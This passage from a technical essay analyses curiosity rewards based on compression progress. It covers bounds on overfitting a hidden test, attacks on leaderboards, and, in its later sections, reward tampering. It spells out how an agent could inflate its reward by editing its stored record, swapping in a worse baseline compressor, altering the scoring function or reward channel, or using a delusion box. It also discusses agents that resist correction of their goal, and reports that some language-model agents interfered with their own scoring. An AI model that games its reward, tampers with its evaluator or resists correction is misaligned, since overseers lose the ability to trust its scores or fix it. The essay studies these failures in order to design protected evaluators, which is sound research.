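total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

In the proof, the sum of rewards telescopes, so only the starting and final measurements remain, and each is wrong by at most Δ. If the true code length falls from 3.0 bits per item to 2.0 and Δ is 0.2, the measured length may fall from 3.2 to 1.8. The agent then earns 1.4 for a true improvement of 1.0. It can't earn the extra 0.4 again, however many updates it makes.

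For a class of N models and a test of n items, the standard estimate is

Δ = R × √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

R is the range of possible code lengths for one item, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If the model never gives the correct answer a probability below 1/1,024, R is 10 bits. With 1,000 possible models, 10,000 test items and δ = 0.05, Δ is about 0.23 bits per item. Quadrupling the number of items would halve Δ. In Mittal and Gupta's experiments, the gap shrank in proportion to n^(−0.527), close to the n^(−0.5) in the formula.

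The formula is much less useful for neural networks. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each can take 2^16,000,000 different forms. With 10,000 test items, Δ is about 235 bits, although no code length can be off by more than 10. Reducing Δ to 0.23 would take about ten billion items. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the formula guarantees nothing in such cases. A network may still behave well on a small test, but the size of its model class doesn't ensure that.

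### What noise can earn

On a finite test, the entropy limit on total reward (the starting code length minus the entropy) rises by 2Δ. Suppose part of the test asks for the colours of cells, and each cell's colour was picked at random from ten. Even the best predictor needs 3.32 bits for each new cell. A model that has memorised the colours of the test cells can encode them in fewer bits, although it has learned nothing about other cells. The entropy limit therefore protects against rewarding noise only as long as the model can't memorise the test.

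### Breaking one condition at a time

In the experiments, the model had to predict how a rule would transform one small coloured grid into another. In the clipping test described earlier, the signed total of −0.072 matched the model's true decline, while the clipped total was 1.417.

Another test measured progress on the agent's own stream. The agent earned a total reward of 29.0 to 30.0, but its progress on the hidden test was only 0.72 to 0.74, so measuring on the stream overstated progress by a factor of about 40. When Mittal and Gupta biased the stream more strongly, progress on the hidden test became slightly negative.

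The difference is probably this large because the stream changes from one update to the next. The agent gets the full reward for the model's improvement on each batch it trains on, but any resulting loss on earlier batches isn't measured, so it doesn't offset the rewards. Mittal and Gupta give a simple case of complete failure, in which the hidden test depends on one skill and the stream on another. The agent improves at the stream's skill while getting worse at the tested one.

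*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) describes several ways to measure a model's progress. Prediction gain compares the model's loss on a sample before and after training on that sample. Self prediction gain uses a second sample from the same task, so memorising the training sample doesn't help. Target prediction gain measures the change in loss on the task the designer cares about. Only target prediction gain resembles a hidden test, because the other two can be high on a worthless task.

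Mittal and Gupta then gave the model direct access to a 24-item test and trained it on those items. Its apparent progress was 2.39, while its true progress on new items was −1.50. The reward was signed and the test was fixed, but the model had enough capacity to memorise the answers.

### How scores reveal a hidden test

An agent can overfit a test without seeing any of its items, because every score contains a little information about them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack on machine-learning competitions. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and an attacker submits 1,000 sets of random answers. About half of the sets score above 50 percent by luck, with an average lead of roughly 0.6 percentage points. The attacker keeps these sets and, for each question, submits the answer that most of them contain. The small leads add up, so the combined set scores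 about 61 percent on the test, although it would still score about 50 percent on new questions.

Mittal and Gupta ran an attack that used only released scores. The attacker made 8,000 queries to a test of 200 items, and in all 20 runs the test overstated the attacker's progress by more than the theorem's allowance of 2Δ. The average overstatement was 3.24, while 2Δ was 1.64. A gap above 2Δ means that the attacker had built models outside the class for which Δ was calculated, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem.

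The attack used a simplified test in which each item was a single grid cell. It succeeded in all 20 runs on tests of up to 800 items and in none on tests of 3,200 or more. On a test of the size used for training, the overstatement stayed within the allowance. The danger is greatest when a small test is queried many times, as it would be if a reward followed every update.

### Four ways to release less information

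Mittal and Gupta repeated the attack with four rules that limit what the attacker learns from each query.

| Release rule | Average overstatement (allowance 1.64) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Score on a fresh subsample | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score at the end | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

Fresh subsampling scores each query on a new random sample of the test set. This adds noise, so the attacker finds it harder to tell which changes helped, but the noise averages out over many queries. The overstatement was already 84 percent of the allowance, and more queries might well have pushed it over.

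Rounding hides small differences between scores if the steps are coarse enough. Blum and Hardt show that the steps must be larger than about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for a test of 4,000 items. The competition site Kaggle rounded to 0.00001 at the time, which gave almost no protection. But with coarse rounding, an agent rewarded for progress usually earns nothing for improvements smaller than one step until several add up.

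The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method, releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the participant sees the previous best again. With a margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score can improve at most about 100 times, so even a million queries reveal little. Even without a margin, only about ten of 8,000 random submissions would beat all the earlier ones.

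Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas the error of a leaderboard that reports exact scores can grow with the square root of that number. They also re-ranked 1,785 real Kaggle submissions using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The ranking was almost the same as the original, so the method can resist an attack without distorting an ordinary competition.

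However, the Ladder works like the best-so-far rule when used as a reward. A signed reward is useful because it penalizes forgetting, and a designer who adopts the Ladder loses that penalty.

If only one score is released, at the end of training, the attacker has nothing to adapt to. But the agent then receives a single reward for its entire training, so the controller gets little information about which actions led to that reward.

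### How far the Ladder can be trusted

The Ladder may be unsafe in other settings, even though its overstatement was 0.00 in one experiment. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions. Each submission used a random rule to choose which of two existing models answered each question. The attacker learned a submission's score only when that score set a new record, and then combined the record-setting rules by majority vote.

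On average, the final submission ranked first on the reused questions in 48.5 percent of trials, but it never ranked first on the held-out questions. Ranking first required no minimum lead in these trials, whereas the Ladder requires one. On one benchmark, requiring a lead of more than half a percentage point reduced the rate of false winners from 56.0 to 8.4 percent. Much of the protection evidently comes from the margin, although a larger margin also hides more real improvements.

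The attack worked better when the attacker also saw separate scores for each task. A submission's scores became public unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The share of false winners then rose to 95.2 percent. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the number of test items needed grows exponentially with the number of separate scores, until it reaches the square root of the number of submissions. A single overall score reveals less than separate rewards for each skill, though a designer may want separate rewards to steer an agent's learning.

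### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a different way to protect a test. Their method, Thresholdout, has access to both the training data and the hidden holdout, and answers each query as follows:

1. It calculates the result on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus a little random noise, it returns the training result.
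3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with noise added, and reduces a fixed budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst already has the training data, so an answer from step 2 reveals almost nothing about the holdout except that the two results agree. Thresholdout can therefore answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them show overfitting.

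To demonstrate the problem, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 random attributes for each data point and assigned the labels at random. An analyst picked the 500 attributes that seemed to predict the labels best in both the training data and the holdout. The resulting classifier appeared to be over 63 percent accurate on both, although no classifier could do better than 50 percent. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was valid, and the analyst still found a good classifier when 20 of the attributes carried information about the labels.

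With a signed reward, the total can't exceed the true improvement by more than 0.2 bits if every reported code length is within 0.1 bits of the true one and each closing figure is reused as the next opening figure. But an agent that picks its own training data will often do much better on those data than on the test set, as the fortyfold difference in Mittal and Gupta's experiment illustrates. Each comparison that showed such a gap would use up part of the budget, so the rewards would soon stop.

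### Counting the answers instead of the models

Limiting feedback can also avoid the empty bound for neural networks. If an agent never sees the test items, its final model can depend on them only through the answers it received. The designer can then use the number of possible answer sequences as N, however large the network is.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tried this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* with AI agents that design and train machine-learning models. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether it had beaten its previous best. With at most 50 attempts, about 14 million sequences of answers can lead to a seventh improvement. On a classification test with 5,000 items, this limits the error in measured accuracy to 4.7 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence that the limit holds for all the improvements at once. On all eight datasets, agents given only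 these yes-or-no answers did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores.

The protection depended on keeping the items hidden. When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise their score by any means, 38 of 102 recorded models scored over 10 percent better on those examples than on a separate holdout. Some agents trained on the validation data.

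Rewarding every update would require many more answers. If an agent receives a million answers, 100 of which indicate a new record, the same formula requires about 230,000 test items for a 4.7-point margin. Even the simplest signed reward indicates whether each update helped or hurt. A million such answers have 2^1,000,000 possible sequences, so the test would need about 157 million items for the same margin. Penalising every loss therefore makes it harder to keep the test hidden. The designer can reduce this problem by measuring progress less often.

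These are worst-case figures. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of over a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting, even though competitors reused the tests heavily. One explanation, which *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) takes from earlier research, is that models trained on the same benchmark often make very similar predictions, which leaves fewer chance differences to exploit. But an agent trained to raise the score may search much harder for such differences than people who are trying to build good models.

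### How much better the agents learned

Mittal and Gupta's evidence that the reward helps an agent learn is weaker than their evidence that it is hard to game. In their experiment with learnable and noisy puzzle families, the progress reward raised accuracy only slightly, from 0.376 with random choice to 0.387. A learner that practised only the learnable families, which requires knowing in advance which ones are noise, reached 0.391. The progress reward therefore achieved about three quarters of that learner's 0.015 improvement over random choice.

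The progress reward also cut the share of practice spent on noise only slightly, from 25 percent to 21.9 percent. A single update barely changes the score on the hidden test, so the learner probably had trouble telling which families were helping. The progress reward had a clearer advantage over prediction error, which led the learner to spend 50.4 percent of its practice on noise and left it less accurate than the progress reward did in all 20 runs.

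Even honest progress on the test may not be the kind the designer wanted. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 percent of the time but always assigns its answer a probability of 90 percent. Encoding the true answer to each question then takes about 1.42 bits on average. If the model lowers its stated probability to 60 percent, encoding takes only 0.97 bits, so the agent is rewarded for saving 0.45 bits per question without changing any of the model's answers. Mittal and Gupta confirmed that adjusting a model's confidence changes its code length but not its accuracy. Better-judged confidence is a real improvement in prediction, and the agent can collect this reward only once.

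### What a fixed test costs

The limit that prevents farming also caps the reward for real learning. If a model starts at 3 bits per item and the test set's entropy is 1 bit per item, the agent can earn at most 2 bits per item in total, plus the small allowance for measurement error. Near that limit, further improvements are smaller than the measurement noise, so the reward can no longer guide exploration, even if the agent still has much to learn outside the test set.

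Public benchmarks for language models often become uninformative in a similar way. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 were highly saturated. Larger tests were less saturated. Private tests did no better than public ones, but only four were private, so this comparison is weak. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that a benchmark can become uninformative when models train against it repeatedly.

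A fixed test also gives no reward for discoveries in subjects it doesn't cover. An agent tested only on grid puzzles earns nothing for learning chess, and it isn't penalized if it forgets chess to make room for more grid puzzles.

Measuring progress on a fixed test set conflicts directly with open-ended learning. Hughes and colleagues define a system as open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable, a definition that *ROTATE* (2025) sets out formally. The output is novel if an observer who stops learning at any point finds some later products harder and harder to predict, and learnable if seeing more of the past makes later products easier to predict. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) notes that this definition excludes unintelligible output such as television noise. Nothing new appears in a fixed test, so the agent's reward must eventually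 run out even if new things to learn keep appearing in its environment.

The designer must also decide what the test contains and in what proportions. If it has 900 grid puzzles and 100 questions about biology, saving one bit on every puzzle earns nine times as much as saving one bit on every biology question. The theorem guarantees that the agent has improved on this mixture but, as Mittal and Gupta themselves point out, it can't show that the mixture was sensible.

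### Replacing the test

A designer can replace an overused test set with new items from the same distribution. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, using the old one only for validation. This protects later measurements, but the agent keeps any reward it earned by overfitting the earlier tests. Each test can overstate progress by 2Δ, so ten tests in a row could overstate it by 20Δ in total.

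The designer can remove this accumulation by scoring the same model on both tests at the changeover and adjusting the reward for the difference. If the model needs 2.0 bits per item on the old test and 2.4 on the new one, the designer subtracts 0.4 from the agent's reward. The sum then telescopes as before, so the total overstatement is at most 2Δ, as with one test, provided both tests come from the same distribution.

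Replacing test items doesn't by itself raise the limit on total reward, because the agent is still learning the same distribution. To keep the reward going, the designer has to add new kinds of items. If these replace the old kinds, the agent can again gain reward by forgetting. It could forget a retired subject without losing any reward, then earn reward for relearning it if the subject came back.

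Some benchmarks already change in this way. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes LiveBench, whose organisers regularly add questions based on recent news and papers and keep the newest ones private. The paper warns that a changing test costs more to maintain, may leak from public sources, and makes scores difficult to compare. Many subjects also lack a steady supply of new material.

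### Letting the test grow

Adding new items while keeping the old ones is safer. But the total reward then depends on how many bits the agent's model needs for each item when the designer adds it, just as with a growing history. An agent that delays learning until the new items arrive earns more than one that has already learned the subject. Hiding the schedule makes this harder to exploit, but an agent that doesn't discount future rewards could still postpone learning until the test stopped growing.

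The designer could remove this incentive by keeping a frozen copy of the starting model. When the designer adds an item, the agent receives the frozen copy's code length minus its current model's code length. If the frozen copy needs 3 bits for each of 1,000 new items and the current model needs 2, the agent earns 1,000 bits for what it already knows. After that, the usual signed reward applies to the whole test. The total in bits is the same as if every item had been in the test from the start, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. Each addition raises the limit on total reward, but the designer has to store one extra model and run it on the new items.

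The agent must still have no influence over which items the designer adds. A designer may be tempted to add examples that the current model gets wrong. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses a process in which people find a model's errors, mix them into the data, and train the next model on the result. If each round of training leaves an error rate of ε, a majority vote of the first three models can reduce it to around ε². An error rate of 5 percent would fall to something on the order of 0.25 percent.

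After that, progress can stall, because each new model may forget examples that earlier ones had right. Wrong labels make things worse. A good model's predictions differ from them, so people looking for its errors collect more and more mislabelled examples. Shirali and colleagues studied data used for training, but a hidden test built from a model's errors would accumulate wrong labels in the same way. By choosing what to get wrong, the agent could also influence which items the designer added to the test.

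Adding the agent's own discoveries to the test set would give the agent even more control over it. A new theorem might be worth adding, but if items only have to be novel and learnable, a new block from a pattern device might also qualify. The designer would need an independent judge to tell them apart, and the agent could then earn reward by persuading the judge to accept easy items.

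## Altering the record, the compressor or the reward signal

A hidden test set limits the reward only while the agent can't change the test, the scoring code or the resulting score. Mittal and Gupta make this an explicit assumption of their guarantee and advise designers to treat the test as "a protected measurement instrument". An agent that gets past the protection can collect reward without learning anything. Researchers call this reward tampering or wireheading. Hibbard (2011) explains in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the term "wireheading" comes from rats that neglected to eat in order to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

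The reward is the old compressor's code length minus the new one's, measured on the same history. An agent could therefore alter the stored history, the old compressor, the function that computes code length, or the resulting reward value.

### Editing the record

In the flickering lamp example, the agent has stored 8,000 readings, which its compressor encodes in 5,000 bits. Suppose the agent can write to the record and changes every reading to "off" after the evaluator has measured the old compressor but before it measures the new one. The same compressor now needs only about 2,000 bits, so the agent earns a reward of about 3,000 even if training changed nothing. It then restores the original readings before the next round and earns about 3,000 more by changing them again.

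A signed reward doesn't prevent this. Restoring the readings makes the code 3,000 bits longer, but this happens between rounds, so the evaluator never measures the loss.

The designer could freeze the record during each round, but the agent could still edit it beforehand. It might overwrite the readings with a random block of 20 bits, repeated 400 times. If the old compressor stores unfamiliar data at one bit per reading, it needs 8,000 bits. After training, the new compressor needs about 100, and the agent earns the difference, about 7,900 bits. In the next round it writes a different block. This has the same effect as a pattern device, except that the agent doesn't have to build or watch anything, and each edit destroys real data.

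If each round's closing figure became the next round's opening figure, the agent would lose reward for restoring the lamp readings. But the designer would still have to add the code length of new observations to the opening figure as they arrive. Suppose the agent watches 1,000 fair coin flips, which add 1,000 bits, and then overwrites them with 1,000 heads, which compress to almost nothing. It gets nearly 1,000 bits of reward for erasing noise and can do the same with every new batch, so its total reward has no limit even though the evaluator now counts every loss. The entropy limit normally stops an agent from getting reward for noise, but it applies only while the record still contains the flips.

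### Replacing the old compressor

The agent could replace the stored copy of the old compressor with an untrained one that uses one bit per reading. On the lamp record, the replacement needs 8,000 bits and the real compressor needs 5,000, so the agent earns a reward of 3,000. Repeating the swap ten times earns 30,000. Unlike an agent that forgets and relearns, this one keeps a good compressor throughout.

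The agent earns more if the replacement compressor predicts worse than an untrained one. Suppose the replacement assigns a probability of only 1/1,024 to the lamp keeping its state. The lamp does so in about 6,800 of the 8,000 readings, and each of these takes ten bits. The replacement therefore needs about 68,000 bits, for a reward of 63,000. The reward has no upper limit because code length has none.

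These rewards are all positive, so a signed rule subtracts nothing. The designer can remove the gain by reusing the last measured code length instead of measuring the old compressor again, provided the agent can't edit that figure. Storing the best compressor so far guards against forgetting but creates another file to protect, because an agent that overwrote it could earn reward for all its old discoveries again.

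### Changing the measure or the reward itself

An agent that can edit the code-length function could earn reward without altering the data or the compressors. It could make the function return a figure 1,000 bits lower at each measurement than at the one before. The rewards would still telescope, but Mittal and Gupta's limit on the total would no longer hold, because it also requires code length to have a minimum, and the edited function could return ever larger negative numbers.

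A small change in what the compressor is allowed to do can have a similar effect. If Schmidhuber's compressor can open the file containing the history, a 100-bit instruction to copy the file will reproduce all 8,000 lamp readings, and the agent earns 4,900 bits. The evaluator therefore has to run the compressor without giving it access to that file.

The agent could also leave the whole calculation alone and overwrite its result. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes an inner reward, ř, from the reward the agent observes, r:

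r = d(ř)

Normally the function d leaves the reward unchanged. An agent that controls d can make it return the same high number whatever the inner reward is. If the controller could write a million into its reward channel at every step, it would have no incentive to pursue real discoveries.

### The delusion box

Whether an agent would use such control depends on what it maximises. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compared four idealised agents, each with a "delusion box" between the world and its senses. At every step, the agent chooses an action and a program for the box, which processes the world's output before the agent observes it. At first the box leaves that output unchanged.

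| Agent | What it maximises | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which is part of what it observes | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by observations, as early as possible | Displays the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Displays a predictable sequence |
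| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible worlds | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent expects an average of r̄ without the box, Ring and Orseau calculate that it will use the box when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly at a lower one. This upper bound is 67 percent for an agent that expects 0.5 and 91 percent for one that expects 0.9, which has less to gain.

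The knowledge-seeking agent starts with a large set of programs that might describe its world, each with a prior probability. Every observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else. The agent's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the combined prior probability of the programs that remain after history h, so it prefers observations that eliminate as much of that probability as possible. The box can only display what the agent's own program produces. Once the agent knows about the box, a made-up display can't help it distinguish between possible outside worlds, so it has to let the world's real output through.

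Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent assumes that the agent already knows the true world, and they expect a version that has to learn to behave similarly.

They also consider worlds that can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can give itself the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact. An agent that controlled its own compression-progress reward would likewise have a reason to resist repair.

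### Would an agent rewarded for compression progress resist the box?

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* introduced the knowledge-seeking agent, which aims to explore the world as well as possible instead of pursuing rewards. The utility −ρ(h) suits a world without randomness. In a random world it would lead the agent back to the noisy TV, because every fair coin flip roughly halves ρ(h), whichever way the coin lands.

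In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed a version of the agent for random worlds. It values information about which world it is in. Suppose it thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If it sees tails, it learns that the coin is fair and gains one bit of information. Further flips can't change its beliefs, so they are worth nothing to it. Orseau and colleagues show that the agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

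An agent rewarded for compression progress would share this resistance only if its compressor had unlimited computing power. The agent's history includes its own actions, and therefore the program it gave the box. An ideal compressor would use that program to predict the display from the start, leaving no progress to reward. A limited compressor might fail to do this, in which case the agent could program the box to show a new repeating block every hour, or a pseudorandom stream followed by its seed, and earn as much reward as it would from a real device. A knowledge-seeking agent would learn almost nothing about the world from such a display.

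A knowledge-seeking agent calculates the value of a plan from its own beliefs, whereas Schmidhuber's controller receives a number and learns to increase it. This makes the controller a reinforcement-learning agent in Ring and Orseau's sense. If it can write to the channel that carries the number, it has a reason to do so, however carefully the designer chose the formula for compression progress.

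### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber proposes the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, as a way to maximise curiosity rewards. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its code and its objective, here the expected sum of future curiosity rewards. It rewrites its code only after proving that the change serves this objective better than continuing to search for alternatives. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck with a change that only looks good compared with similar ones.

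The Gödel machine's proof requirement prevents rewrites that would lower the expected reward by mistake. It doesn't prevent the machine from raising the reward by tampering, and Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would still use the delusion box.

Whether the machine can gain by tampering depends on how the axioms define the reward. If they define it as the number in a certain part of memory, the machine can prove that it would benefit from a routine that writes a large number there. That proof might be short, whereas it would be much harder to prove that a new learning method will find more patterns in an unknown world. The search could therefore find a proof for tampering first. If the axioms instead define the reward as the bits saved in compressing the history that actually occurred, overwriting the number brings no gain.

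### Judging a rewrite by the present goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied when an agent would change its own goal. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Whether it makes the change depends on how it evaluates the future.

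A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. If it replaces its function with one that always returns 1, it expects a score of 1 at every step, which adds up to 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. No other choice can score higher, so replacing the function is optimal even if the agent then loses every game.

A realistic agent judges the whole future by its present utility function and takes into account how a rewrite would change its behaviour. It predicts that it would play badly and win fewer games if every move earned full marks, so it rejects the new utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, it will make only changes that preserve its performance under the original utility function. Hibbard had proved that at least one optimal policy leaves the utility function unchanged, which doesn't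 rule out other optimal policies that change it.

An ignorant agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if a rewrite wouldn't affect its later actions. It is indifferent between rewriting and not rewriting, and could damage itself by accident.

Suppose an agent could replace its code-length function with one that reports 1,000 bits less at each measurement than at the last. A hedonistic agent expects 1,000 bits of reward per step and makes the change. A realistic agent sees that the change saves no bits by its present measure and would leave it with no reason to explore. Everitt and colleagues warn that building an agent to maximise its reward at every step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, gives it an incentive to make the change, as the hedonistic agent does.

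An agent that protects its present goal will also protect any mistakes in it. If the designer discovered that the code-length function ignored the size of the model, the agent would have a reason to resist a correction. It might also turn off its own random exploration, because exploration usually lowers the score it expects.

The theorem also doesn't stop an agent from falsifying the inputs to its utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess agent could still alter the chess program to report high rewards without any wins. An agent rewarded for compression progress could similarly leave the code-length function alone and edit the record.

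### Rewards based on a model of the world

Hibbard's solution defines utility in terms of the state of the world rather than observations. The agent infers a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculates its utility from what the model implies about the world's state.

He illustrates this with a world of three on-off variables, s, r and v, which follow a repeating cycle. At each step, s has a 1 percent chance of taking the wrong value. The agent can observe s and v, and it scores a point whenever it correctly guesses r, which it can't see. It can also replace its observations with values it chooses. Because r always equals the previous value of s, an agent that keeps observing can guess correctly every time. If it feeds itself false values, unseen errors build up, and after about 175 steps its guesses would be right only about 57 percent of the time. The agent therefore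 does better by leaving its observations alone.

Hibbard supports the approach with two simple examples but no general proof. He notes that in a world without randomness, an agent with an accurate model doesn't need further observations, so it loses nothing by deceiving itself. The designer must also describe in advance which parts of the world matter, in a form that the agent can match to its model. This is impossible if the environment is completely unknown, which is when curiosity rewards are most useful.

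A designer could apply the idea by rewarding bits saved on events that, according to the agent's current model, really happened. An agent considering whether to overwrite the record of 1,000 coin flips would know that the flips had happened and that erasing them would save nothing. After the edit, however, a later model would have only the false record to learn from. The defence therefore works for an agent that evaluates plans before acting, but not for one that edits the record by chance, receives a reward from the evaluator and learns to repeat the edit.

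An agent can also target the people who supply its rewards. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) considers an AI that learns human values and might try to change the people it learns from. He proposes evaluating outcomes at one time by the values people held at another. If human judges decided which of an agent's discoveries to add to a test, the designer could similarly use standards the judges set before the agent could influence them.

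### Protecting the record

An append-only record lets the agent add observations but not change or delete earlier ones. An evaluator can enforce this by giving each entry a short digital fingerprint, computed from that entry and all earlier ones, and keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint where the agent can't write. If the agent changed an old entry, the recomputed fingerprint would no longer match the copy, and the evaluator would notice. A 256-bit fingerprint adds very little storage.

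This would expose the edits to the lamp readings and coin flips, but false data from a delusion box or useless patterns from a device could still enter the record. The designer could also no longer delete faulty readings or private information.

Without a protected reference, edits can be very hard to detect. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, studied an idealised agent whose memory the environment can change. The agent can check whether it would really have taken each recorded action, and a wrong action proves that the record is false. But the environment can avoid detection as follows:

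1. It lets the agent act normally for a while.
2. It deletes the most recent part of the agent's memory.
3. It changes the last remaining observation.
4. It lets the agent continue from there, and later repeats the process.

Every recorded action is still one that the agent would have chosen, so the record passes the check even as the number of edits keeps growing. A reliable clock would reveal the missing time, but Orseau and Ring argue that if an agent's behaviour eventually becomes predictable, the environment can work out the actions for a complete false record of the right length. This could happen to prediction-seeking and reinforcement-learning agents any number of times. They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent would stay unpredictable, which limits undetected edits to a finite number. Encrypting the memory could work only in environments that give the agent some way to change it.

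Edits to the record are harder for an evaluator to detect if the agent itself makes them. The agent can run its own controller on invented observations and record the resulting actions, so that the actions in the false record match the observations. Checking the record for consistency is then not enough, and the fingerprint has to be kept out of the agent's reach.

### Separating the evaluator

A separate evaluator keeps its own copies of the record, the previous compressor and the code-length function. It calculates each reward and saves the result in a log that the agent can't edit. The controller's learning algorithm should take its rewards from that log, so the agent gains nothing by overwriting the number it receives. The designer has to protect the learning algorithm too, or the agent could change how the algorithm uses the log.

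Schmidhuber's scheme already separates the compressor's training from the controller, but two processes on the same computer may still share memory and files. Running the evaluator on another computer is safer but requires copying the compressor for every measurement. For a 140-gigabyte compressor, 1,000 measurements would mean transferring 140 terabytes. Measuring less often reduces the amount of data transferred but gives the controller less guidance.

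The evaluator must also run a compressor supplied by the agent. If the compressor can be any program, it might interfere with the evaluator's computer. Accepting only the weights of a fixed type of network reduces this risk, but it prevents the agent from inventing a completely different kind of compressor.

In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that some language-model agents had interfered with the scoring of their own work. These cases involved scores for assigned tasks, not compression progress, but they show that designers can't rely on agents to leave an accessible scoring system alone.

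Training an agent to judge plans by the present measure could reduce its incentive to tamper, and a separate evaluator reduces its opportunities to do so. The separate evaluator is easier to test because the designer can attempt unauthorised edits and see whether they succeed. The designer has no comparably direct way to confirm that a trained neural network judges its plans by the present measure in every situation.
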